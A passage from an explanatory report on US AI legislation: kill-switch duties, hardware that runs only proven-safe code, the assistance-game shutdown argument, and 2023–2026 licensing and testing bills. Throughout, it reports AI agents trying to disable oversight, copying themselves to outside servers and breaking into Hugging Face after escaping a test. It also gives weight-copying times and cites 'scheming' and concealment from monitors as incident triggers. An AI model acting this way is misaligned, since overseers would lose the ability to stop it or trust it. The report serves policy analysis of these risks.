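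The developer's switch is useless if the agent has copied the model itself. The 175 billion parameters that Russell attributed to ChatGPT would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 47 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute took three days to notice its misbehaving agents in July 2026, then stopped them within an hour. A kill switch therefore needs automatic monitoring and limits on outgoing data, because a person who has to read a report first will probably act too late.

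The switch must also work against a system that tries to prevent its use, and a rehearsal with a cooperative model is weak evidence that it will. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping the switch outside the system's reach, for example in the power supply or the network equipment.

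### Computers that refuse unknown programs

A termination duty does not stop people who ignore the law. Russell told Blumenthal that, besides the defenses Bengio wanted, society might need a very different kind of "digital ecosystem". Ordinary computers run almost any program unless antivirus software recognizes it as harmful. Russell wanted to reverse this. His written testimony contrasts type-A machines, which run anything unless it is known to be malicious, with type-B machines, which "run nothing unless it's known to be safe".

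He proposed building the check into the hardware because software is free to copy, and a criminal can download a model and delete its safeguards. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so a criminal could not make versions of those chips that lack the check.

The first version of the check would use cryptographic signatures. A software company runs its program through a formula that uses a secret key, and attaches the result. The computer checks the result with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the program. iPhones already work much like this. But a signature only shows who approved a program. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in a software update from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed it. Signatures also need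 an authority to decide who may sign, a requirement Russell called cumbersome and potentially restrictive.

Russell preferred programs that come with a proof of safety. The computer scientist George Necula described this method, called proof-carrying code, in a 1997 paper that Russell cited. The computer's owner publishes a safety rule, the programmer supplies a proof that the program obeys it, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

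Suppose a rule allows a program to write only to ten memory slots, numbered 0 to 9. The program sets a counter *i* to 0. As long as *i* is less than 10, it writes a zero into slot *i*, adds 1 to *i* and repeats. The programmer attaches one statement, that *i* is at least 0 whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. The computer has to check three things.

1. The statement is true at the start, because *i* is 0.
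2. If the statement is true and *i* is less than 10, then *i* is between 0 and 9, so the program writes to a permitted slot.
3. Adding 1 to a number that is at least 0 gives another number that is at least 0, so the statement is still true on the next round.

These checks cover every round of the loop, and they would take no longer if it ran ten billion times. If the programmer had mistakenly written "less than 11", the second check would fail, because *i* could be 10, and the computer would not run the program. Finding the right statement can require skill, but checking it is mechanical. The programmer doesn't have to be trusted either, because if someone alters the program and the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the rule.

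The method puts the burden of proof on the supplier, as Russell wanted for AI in general. A type-B machine would therefore reject even harmless programs if their developers could not supply a proof. Russell acknowledged the method had not been widely adopted and said the switch would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He suggested software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that ran only on type-B machines. That would persuade ordinary customers to switch, but a criminal could keep an old computer and old software.

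Type-B machines would also give a lot of power to whoever wrote the rule. A government that could block dangerous AI on every computer could also block encrypted messaging. If programmers could prove their software met the rule, they wouldn't need official approval, but somebody would still decide what they had to prove. The proposal is more plausible for AI chips in data centers than for all computers. Developers need those chips for the most capable models, few companies make them, and their owners replace them more often as better ones appear. But a country with its own chip factories could keep making type-A machines unless it joined an agreement.

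### Proving that a language model is safe

The ten-slot proof works because the rule is exact and the program has a simple structure. A large language model has no such simple structure, and libel and help with weapons have no exact definition that a proof could use.

The code that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A programmer might prove that this code never writes to a forbidden slot, but the same proof would hold for a harmless model and a dangerous one, because they differ in their parameters, which the code treats as data. An authority that signs a general program for running models has also, in effect, approved every model that someone might load into it. Any check would have to cover the parameters too.

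A proof about the parameters would need something like the statement about *i*, a fact that stays true at every step and guarantees good behavior. Researchers don't know what such a fact would look like for 175 billion numbers that nobody designed. They have proved limited results for much smaller networks, such as that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular picture cannot change the network's label for it. Russell noted that the field of computer science that works on such proofs overlapped only slightly with AI research.

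Engineers can more easily prove that the software around a model never connects to another computer, which would rule out both break-ins and copying. But customers want agents that send email and book flights, and proving that such an agent will only ever use its connections properly involves the same undefined terms as before.

Russell's long-term answer was a different kind of AI. He told the senators that researchers would eventually develop systems that are "provably safe and beneficial, which can then be mandated". The behavior rules, the recall and the kill switch were meant for the years before that. One approach he listed was the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's wishes but is uncertain what they are. In 2017 he and three colleagues used a simple game of this kind to show when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

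Suppose a machine can take an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the person to decide, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is best because the person has information that the machine lacks.

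If the machine is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10*e*, and the machine does better by ignoring the person when *e* is above 40 percent. The proof also assumes that the machine has the right objective, and nobody knows how to give a language model that objective or check that it has it. Russell admitted in a footnote that assistance games were far from ready to serve as a required template for AI systems. The final stage of his plan therefore has no date, and the temporary rules might have to last for decades.

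### The kill-switch bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, three years after the hearing, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on the shutdown duty, H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) identified the models as a version of GPT and a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

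The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule requiring certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It covers companies that sell access to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. Academic and non-commercial services are exempt, and a company that only published a model's parameters would probably fall outside the definition.

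The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary must determine that one of four things has happened outside structured testing:

- something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
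- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Russell's recall proposal lacked this kind of fast appeal, although a court might still take months.

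The bill leaves out the second half of Russell's duty. A company must have a switch but does not have to use it until the Secretary orders it to, and it has 15 days to report an incident. That may be fast enough for a chatbot with a persistent fault, but a self-copying agent could finish copying itself in an hour. The bill also does not mention copies on other machines or anything the system has created. The department could order the developer to stop its own servers, which would have worked against an agent that relied on them.

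The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, roughly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. The owner of a product that earns $10 billion a year could pay the fine and still make money, unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to step in.

Lieu's office wrote that the bill addressed both the Hugging Face break-in and the June episode in which the government used export controls against Anthropic. It might not cover either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the break-in began inside a test, which the bill's definition of an incident excludes. The government could argue that the test no longer counted as red-teaming once the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. In Anthropic's case, researchers had found a way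 around a model's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model pursuing a goal of its own. An amendment covering any serious harm outside the test environment, however it began, would settle whether the bill applies to the Hugging Face break-in.

Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress should pass the bill that year because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January. If Congress does not, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

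## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley set out what they wanted from an AI law long before the kill-switch bill. Kang (2023), in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, reported their plan for the New York Times after interviewing both men on 7 September 2023, six weeks after Russell testified. They announced it the next day, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections".

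The framework is one page long, about 500 words. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. The framework's five parts cover licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. It contains no definitions, penalties or deadlines, all of which a bill would need.

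### The licensing clause

Companies would have to register with the oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the senators gave GPT-4 as an example) or models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. They would give the body information about their models, and to be licensed they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (controls on the data a company collects and uses) and reporting of adverse incidents.

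The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also monitor AI's development and its effects on the economy, including jobs. Its staff would have to follow "strong conflict of interest rules" because the senators feared regulatory capture and the movement of staff between the regulator and the industry. The senators did not specify those rules, such as how long a former official would have to wait before joining an AI company.

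The senators mixed up registration and licensing. The sentence that sets out the duty requires companies only to "register", while the heading and the conditions refer to licenses. The oversight body could presumably refuse a company that lacked one of the four programs. But companies would have to test their models without having to pass the tests, and nothing in the text lets the body refuse a company that has all four programs but whose model is dangerous.

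The two examples also leave the scope unclear. GPT-4 was the best-known advanced model in September 2023, but by the end of 2024 several developers had published open-weight models of similar ability. If "sophisticated" means as capable as GPT-4, the law would now cover many companies. If it means close to the leading models, the body would have to keep updating the threshold. For high-risk models, the duty falls on the developer, who may not know how customers use the product. For example, a company that sells general image software might not know that a police force was using it to identify faces.

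Read literally, the audit power applies only to companies "seeking" a license, not to those that already have one. The senators probably did not intend this, but it shows that the framework still needed a lot of drafting.

### Lawsuits, exports, labels and safety brakes

Under the second part, the oversight body could take action against AI companies, and individuals could sue them, when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. It would also prohibit some harms that were already emerging: nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. How much the framework would help a person defamed by a chatbot would depend on details that the senators left open. Mark Walters was able to sue OpenAI under existing law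 but lost because of what he had to prove.

The national security part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations.

The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, and users would have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database that included serious incidents.

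The last part would give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and strictly limit generative AI involving children. It would also require "safety brakes" from companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations. Blumenthal had used the same phrase in July for Russell's shutdown mechanism, but in the framework it means telling people that AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. A bank that used AI to refuse a loan would have to tell the applicant and have an employee review the case if asked. This is a useful protection, but it would not stop an agent that was copying itself to other computers.

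### The framework and the July testimony

| Measure | Support in July | In the framework | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Blumenthal, Russell, Bengio | Companies need licenses, but individuals do not, as Bengio had wanted | Taken up |
| New agency | Blumenthal, Russell, Bengio; Amodei would accept any capable agency | An independent oversight body | Taken up |
| Testing before release | Blumenthal and all three witnesses | A company must have a testing program, with no pass mark and no outside testers | Weakened |
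| Incident reporting | Blumenthal, with all three witnesses agreeing | A condition of the license, backed by a public database | Taken up |
| Private right to sue | Both senators, with the witnesses nodding | Included | Taken up |
| Safety brakes | Russell; Amodei agreed when asked | Notice and human review of decisions, with no duty to shut a system down | Weakened |
| List of forbidden behaviors | Russell | None, though the senators would prohibit a few specific harms | Absent |
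| Recall | Russell and Bengio; Amodei and Blumenthal also favored some form of it | None | Absent |
| Proof of safety by the developer | Russell and Bengio, in writing | None | Absent |

Most of the measures that survived were ones the senators already favored. They come from the list Blumenthal opened the July hearing with and from Hawley's June principles. Three of Hawley's four priorities (children, consumers and national security) appear in the framework's headings. Altman, who proposed licensing in May, is more likely to have influenced the licensing clause than anyone who testified in July.

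Incident reporting is the part of the framework most likely to have come from the July hearing. It was not on Blumenthal's opening list, but six weeks later the framework made it a condition of the license. Blumenthal had raised the idea himself, though, and the witnesses only endorsed it.

Amodei may have influenced the export clause. When Hawley asked him in July about Chinese components, he said he worried more about American products ending up in the wrong places. But the Biden administration had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the senators did not need him to suggest the idea.

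It is harder to explain why the senators omitted recall, given how much support it had in July. They may have assumed that a licensing body could also withdraw licenses and so force a product off the market, but the text does not mention withdrawal. They also left out open-weight models, the subject of Blumenthal's last question in July.

The framework was weakest on the ideas that came mainly from Russell. If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server, the company would have to report the incident, the public database would list it, and anyone harmed could sue. But the framework would not require the company to stop the agent or take the product off the market, both of which Russell's plan would have required.

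The senators credited the witnesses only in general terms. Blumenthal's office wrote in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023) that the announcement followed hearings with "industry and academic leaders", and named Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, but not Russell or Bengio. Smith had not yet testified, so the list seems intended to show industry involvement rather than to record where the ideas came from. At the end of the next hearing, Blumenthal said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments" by Altman or other witnesses, but did not.

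The senators' accounts of the July hearing also emphasized other matters. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, began with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, highlighted the role of large technology companies, the supply chain and jobs sent overseas. Russell clearly had the senators' attention, but there is little evidence that he changed what they wanted to put into law.

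### The hearing of 12 September

The subcommittee discussed the framework four days after its announcement, with seven senators present. The witnesses were Smith; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal invited criticism from anyone and said he had "no pride of authorship".

Smith gave the strongest endorsement. America's Newspapers' *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* quotes his written testimony, which called the framework "a strong and positive step". He told the senators that licenses were essential for the most advanced models and the riskiest applications but could not solve every problem. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should still approve drugs, so it would need its own staff who could assess AI. He also asked for safety brakes in Microsoft's original sense, comparing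 them with the circuit breaker in a house.

Smith's support deserves some caution, because Microsoft could afford a license more easily than most companies. It was also a major investor in OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was the senators' example, and it rented out the kind of secure data centers where Smith wanted advanced models to run. But he warned against making licenses so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one.

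Ossoff, who had asked nothing in July, asked whether the law would cover the most powerful models at a given time or every model above a fixed level of ability. He also asked whether a company would need a license to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it. Smith said people in industry and government were still working on the first question. On the second, he preferred a license to deploy, and compared it with the certification Boeing needs for a new aircraft before an airline can fly it. He suggested that developers might also notify an authority when a training run begins and ends. Under his approach, a future GPT model would need a license before release, but Microsoft would not need another one to build the model into its Office software.

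This was narrower than some readers had understood the plan to be. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators wanted to let only licensed companies work on models like GPT-4. Under Smith's reading, an unlicensed company could still build such a model and keep it in its laboratory, where someone might steal it.

Smith also imagined an academic who builds a small open-source model that does only four things well, one of which could help create a dangerous virus. The model is not general-purpose, and perhaps nobody has used it in a high-risk situation yet, so its developer might not have to register under the framework. A law based on the framework could therefore miss the biological risk that Amodei had described in July.

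Dally accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors but argued against regulating the creation of models. The parameters of most models would fit on a large USB drive, he said, and developers could train them anywhere in the world. He wanted rules to depend on consequences, with stricter ones for a model that chose a medical procedure than for one that controlled a building's temperature. This approach works for specialized products but does not settle whether a general-purpose model that can do both jobs needs a license.

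Dally also called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction", because people decide what to connect to a model's output. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally's argument depends on people not making dangerous connections, and they often have good commercial reasons to make them. The agents that attacked a public software project in July 2026 had internet access because the testers gave it to them. Dally's prepared statement was more cautious. According to *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he acknowledged that advanced models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and said nobody should release them until they were safe.

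Dally had the most direct commercial interest in the export clause. He said that no company or country controlled a chokepoint in AI, and that foreign customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, and programmers would write software for those instead. Amodei had told the same subcommittee in July that chips and the equipment to make them were among the main bottlenecks. Dally's point about software is a reason to expect export controls to become less effective over time, but it does not show that they have no effect in the meantime.

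### Hartzog's warning against half measures

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) called a rule a "half measure" if it is necessary but not sufficient, and gives lawmakers the illusion of having done enough without changing companies' financial incentives. He named four: transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles, and giving individuals control over their data. He thought audits, assessments and certifications had the same weakness, because companies had learned to turn them into box-checking.

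He praised the senators for bringing many tools to the problem, but his argument applies to much of their framework. All four license conditions are procedures, and a company could follow them and still release a harmful product. The framework also includes transparency and control over personal data, which are both on his list of half measures.

He did not reject licensing. His written testimony treated it as a way to make companies show that they deserve trust before they enter a market, and he wanted them to justify their systems "by proving they will not harm us". This is close to the burden of proof that Russell had asked for and the senators had left out, so the September hearing let them consider the idea again, this time from a lawyer.

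Hartzog also wanted bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and biometric surveillance in public spaces. He had argued that face surveillance could never be safe, while the senators had used facial recognition as an example of something to license. A ban is easier to enforce where the line is clear, but a law would have to distinguish a camera that scans a crowd from a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner.

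He also proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. A duty of loyalty would bar a company from using what it knows about people against their interests, as the law already bars lawyers from doing to their clients. This addresses the incentives more directly than a testing program does, although courts would need years to work out what loyalty means for a chatbot. *Against AI Half Measures*, an essay by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, made the same case for substantive legal limits. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, singled out his testimony from that week's hearings.

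Hawley's questioning of Smith showed the danger of relying on rules that do not exist. He asked Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot from 13, but Smith would not commit to it, arguing that an eighth-grader might use the tool to learn algebra. Smith said that he was not asking for trust and that this was "why you have a licensing obligation", but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith also said Microsoft could fix faults in hours or days, but Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* noted that Hawley seemed unconvinced, because such fixes come after the harm.

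### The promised bill

CSET, a Georgetown University research center, welcomed the framework and offered its work on AI incidents as a starting point, but pointed out that officials would first have to define the harms that licensed companies must prevent. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warned that the right to sue could lead to many lawsuits against AI companies. The general objections to licensing also applied to the framework, which had no exemption for small companies or researchers.

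Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, expressed the bluntest doubts about timing. He thought most senators knew little about AI beyond its potential to make life better or worse, and were not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected "baby steps", such as his own bill with Senator Brian Schatz, which would require companies to tell consumers when content came from AI and who owned the system.

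Senator Blumenthal told the news site CTInsider that he wanted a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. He repeated his hope of presenting legislation by then in his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The bill did not appear before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The senators worked on some of the framework's subjects separately. On the day of the September hearing, for example, Hawley joined Klobuchar, Susan Collins and Chris Coons in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in federal elections. When Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill on the most advanced systems in September 2025, they based it on a government testing program instead of licensing.

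## Federal licensing and testing bills from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published the first licensing plan since the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It covered only "extreme" AI risks, meaning help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and left out the other subjects of the 2023 hearings, such as election fakes, privacy and jobs. The license they proposed was narrower than the one Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, but much stronger.

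### A license against four dangers

The four senators' proposal would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Several later bills use the same threshold.

An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, in practice. Training at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or 100,000 chips running for 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, the example in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

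A developer would have had to tell the government when it started building such a model and protect the model against theft. It would have needed a license before release, and officials would have considered only whether the model had enough safeguards against the four dangers. Licenses would have come in tiers, so a developer might have been allowed to publish the parameters of a low-risk model but to offer a riskier one only to customers it had vetted.

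The senators' proposal includes two of Russell's ideas. Developers would need prior permission, and they would have to satisfy an official that their models are safe enough. The senators did not list forbidden behaviors or provide for recalls, and they left open whether a group of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency should issue the licenses.

They had settled that question by December 2024, when they and Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and the companies that rent out computing power. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. Romney, who had led the effort, retired from the Senate at the same time.

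A less demanding bill, *S. 3312* (2023), got further. Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced it two months after the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The original version would have required companies to certify for themselves that their highest-risk systems, such as those running critical infrastructure, met federal standards. The Senate Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate in December 2024, but it expired along with the others, and Thune then became majority leader.

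### Hawley and Blumenthal try testing instead

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the most advanced AI systems with a bill that sought evidence before any licensing requirement. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senate bill S. 2938, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI. The Energy Department has experience with secret work because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The program would need that experience because testers cannot publish the questions they use to find out whether a model can help build a weapon.

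The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies one for commercial use. A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. As training became more efficient, Congress would have to act again to cover equally capable models below the threshold.

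Each developer must take part in the program and give the Secretary any information requested, which can include the code, the training data, the parameters and details of how the developer built the system. A developer that does not comply may not release the system, sell it or publish it for download. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill requires the program to "offer" tests and the developer to participate, but no clause requires the tests to be finished before release or the model to pass them. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, overstated these requirements when it described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they could reach the market.

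The penalty depends on whether a company shares the information the Secretary requests, however safe or dangerous its model is. If a company hands over everything and testers find that its model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the department would send the company a formal report on the risks. The company could still release the model the next day without paying a fine. If a start-up with a harmless model refuses to share its training data, perhaps because it fears a copyright lawsuit, it may not release the model and owes at least $1 million for every day that it refuses.

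Officials might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define participation, limit how much material the Secretary may request, set a deadline for the tests, or provide for appeals. A cautious Secretary could therefore argue that a company has not complied until the testers finish, and use the program almost as a licensing system. The bill would also allow an indifferent Secretary to let every model through. It would be better for Congress to specify whether officials can use the program to hold back a model.

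### Incidents to measure

The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by an adversary, loss of control, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also covers attempts, so the failed attack by agents on a public software project in July 2026 would count, although Russell's rule did not clearly cover it.

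Other parts of the definition are too broad for a prohibition. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", so a chatbot that writes a paragraph when its user asked for a table would technically qualify. This does little harm while the definition only determines what testers measure, but Congress would have to narrow the wording before using it to decide which systems to ban.

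The bill makes Russell's red lines a subject of research. It requires the Secretary to study whether systems can copy themselves, help make weapons or deceive people, but no finding leads to a compulsory withdrawal. It omits defamation. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have to find the dangers, whereas Russell wanted the developer to show that there were none.

The bill addresses licensing in a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the Secretary must send to Congress within 360 days of enactment and update at least once a year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures, "licensing requirements" and oversight structures, all based on the test results. It must also propose ways to continuously monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office or agency the oversight would need. Congress would not have to adopt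 these recommendations.

The Secretary would have 90 days to set up the program and 360 to deliver the plan, which could leave as little as nine months of test results to draw on. That is a short time to settle a question witnesses had disagreed about since 2023. The yearly updates would help, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This is close to the order that Anderljung and colleagues had recommended, with expertise and standards before licenses, but it delays enforcement. If the first tests revealed a model dangerous enough to stop, the Secretary could not order the company to do anything. The Secretary could tell Congress and propose options, which the bill says may include nationalization to prevent or manage superintelligence.

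The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day the two men introduced it. Almost a year later, they were still asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter they sent to congressional leaders in September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly expressed fears about the companies' products. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", the senators wrote, pointing to groups of AI agents that had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess.

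### Senator Blackburn's version

In 2026, Marsha Blackburn, who had questioned Russell about privacy in 2023, put the same program into a much larger Senate draft whose title has the initials TRUMP AMERICA AI. Title VI repeats the Hawley–Blumenthal text almost word for word, including the threshold, the bar on release, the minimum fine and the plan that must recommend licensing requirements.

The surrounding titles matter more for some of the harms Russell named. Title VII would let individuals, states and the federal government sue over harm from AI products. Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so someone a chatbot falsely accused could try to sue its developer over a defective product. A developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. This is close to Russell's reply to developers who said they could not prevent such failures.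 A plaintiff who blamed the design would usually still have to show that a safer alternative was reasonable, which is difficult when nobody knows how to build a language model that never makes things up.

Official approval would not fully protect a company in court. A judge could consider that a product complied with federal safety rules, but the court could still find the product defective.

The draft would bar foreign developers from offering their products in the United States unless they named an agent there to receive legal papers. Any developer could meet this condition by filing a form. The draft had no bill number, and Congress has not passed it.

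### Early access without approval

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed S. 5061. The bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The executive order of June 2026 had only invited companies to share their models up to 30 days before release.

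Warner's bill covers a model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety, rather than one that exceeds a computing threshold. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design and revise the tests. This avoids the weaknesses of a computing threshold, but a developer can count operations in advance, whereas under Warner's bill it might not know whether the law applied to its model until someone had tested it.

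Sen. Warner's office (2026) described the bill as establishing a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. The developer would have to hand over the model's parameters and the software needed to run it. But according to King & Spalding, the developer could start selling the model before the NSA finished testing it, and would not need the agency's approval. The NSA would share guidance, which the developer could choose whether to follow. The firm called this a mandatory checkpoint "without a formal licensing regime".

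A developer that denied access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a warning and seven days to comply. That is a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and few large companies would find it a significant expense. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public registry before release. In the terms of the 2023 debate, Warner's bill combines registration with compulsory inspection, but it includes none of Russell's four ideas.

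A separate bill would have created an AI Safety Board and provided for early access 45 days before release, compared with Warner's 21 days. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it in late September 2026.

More time would help testers somewhat. Outside researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within three days of its release, so even three weeks might reveal some faults. Subtler dangers can take longer to find, especially if testers have to work out how much a model would help a beginner. But once testers find a danger, someone needs to be able to stop the release, and extra days of access do not give anyone that power.

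### Talks about a power to block releases

The Senate leadership was discussing that power at the time. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for the most advanced models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models and give federal courts a role.

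If the government has to persuade a judge before it can block a model, the company may be able to release the model while the case goes on, whereas if the government can act first and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market in the meantime. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the second arrangement, in which a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

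They also considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would revive part of Russell's burden of proof, since the developer would have to produce evidence on demand. But the evidence would cover only the developer's conduct, whereas Russell wanted the company to answer for what the model did. A company that took every precaution known to the industry would have met its duty even if its model then broke into other computers.

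The advantage of a reasonable care standard over his is that a company can comply with it. Courts have long applied such standards to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, but usually after an accident, when the facts are known. An official deciding before release would have to judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable against a danger that had never occurred.

The main dispute was over who should run the tests. According to Stan, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that he was working with the other two on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

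On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, although their bill was still the most likely to lead to action that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The talks included the most powerful senator on the subject and the chairman of the committee that would handle the bill, so the failure cannot be blamed on sponsors without influence.

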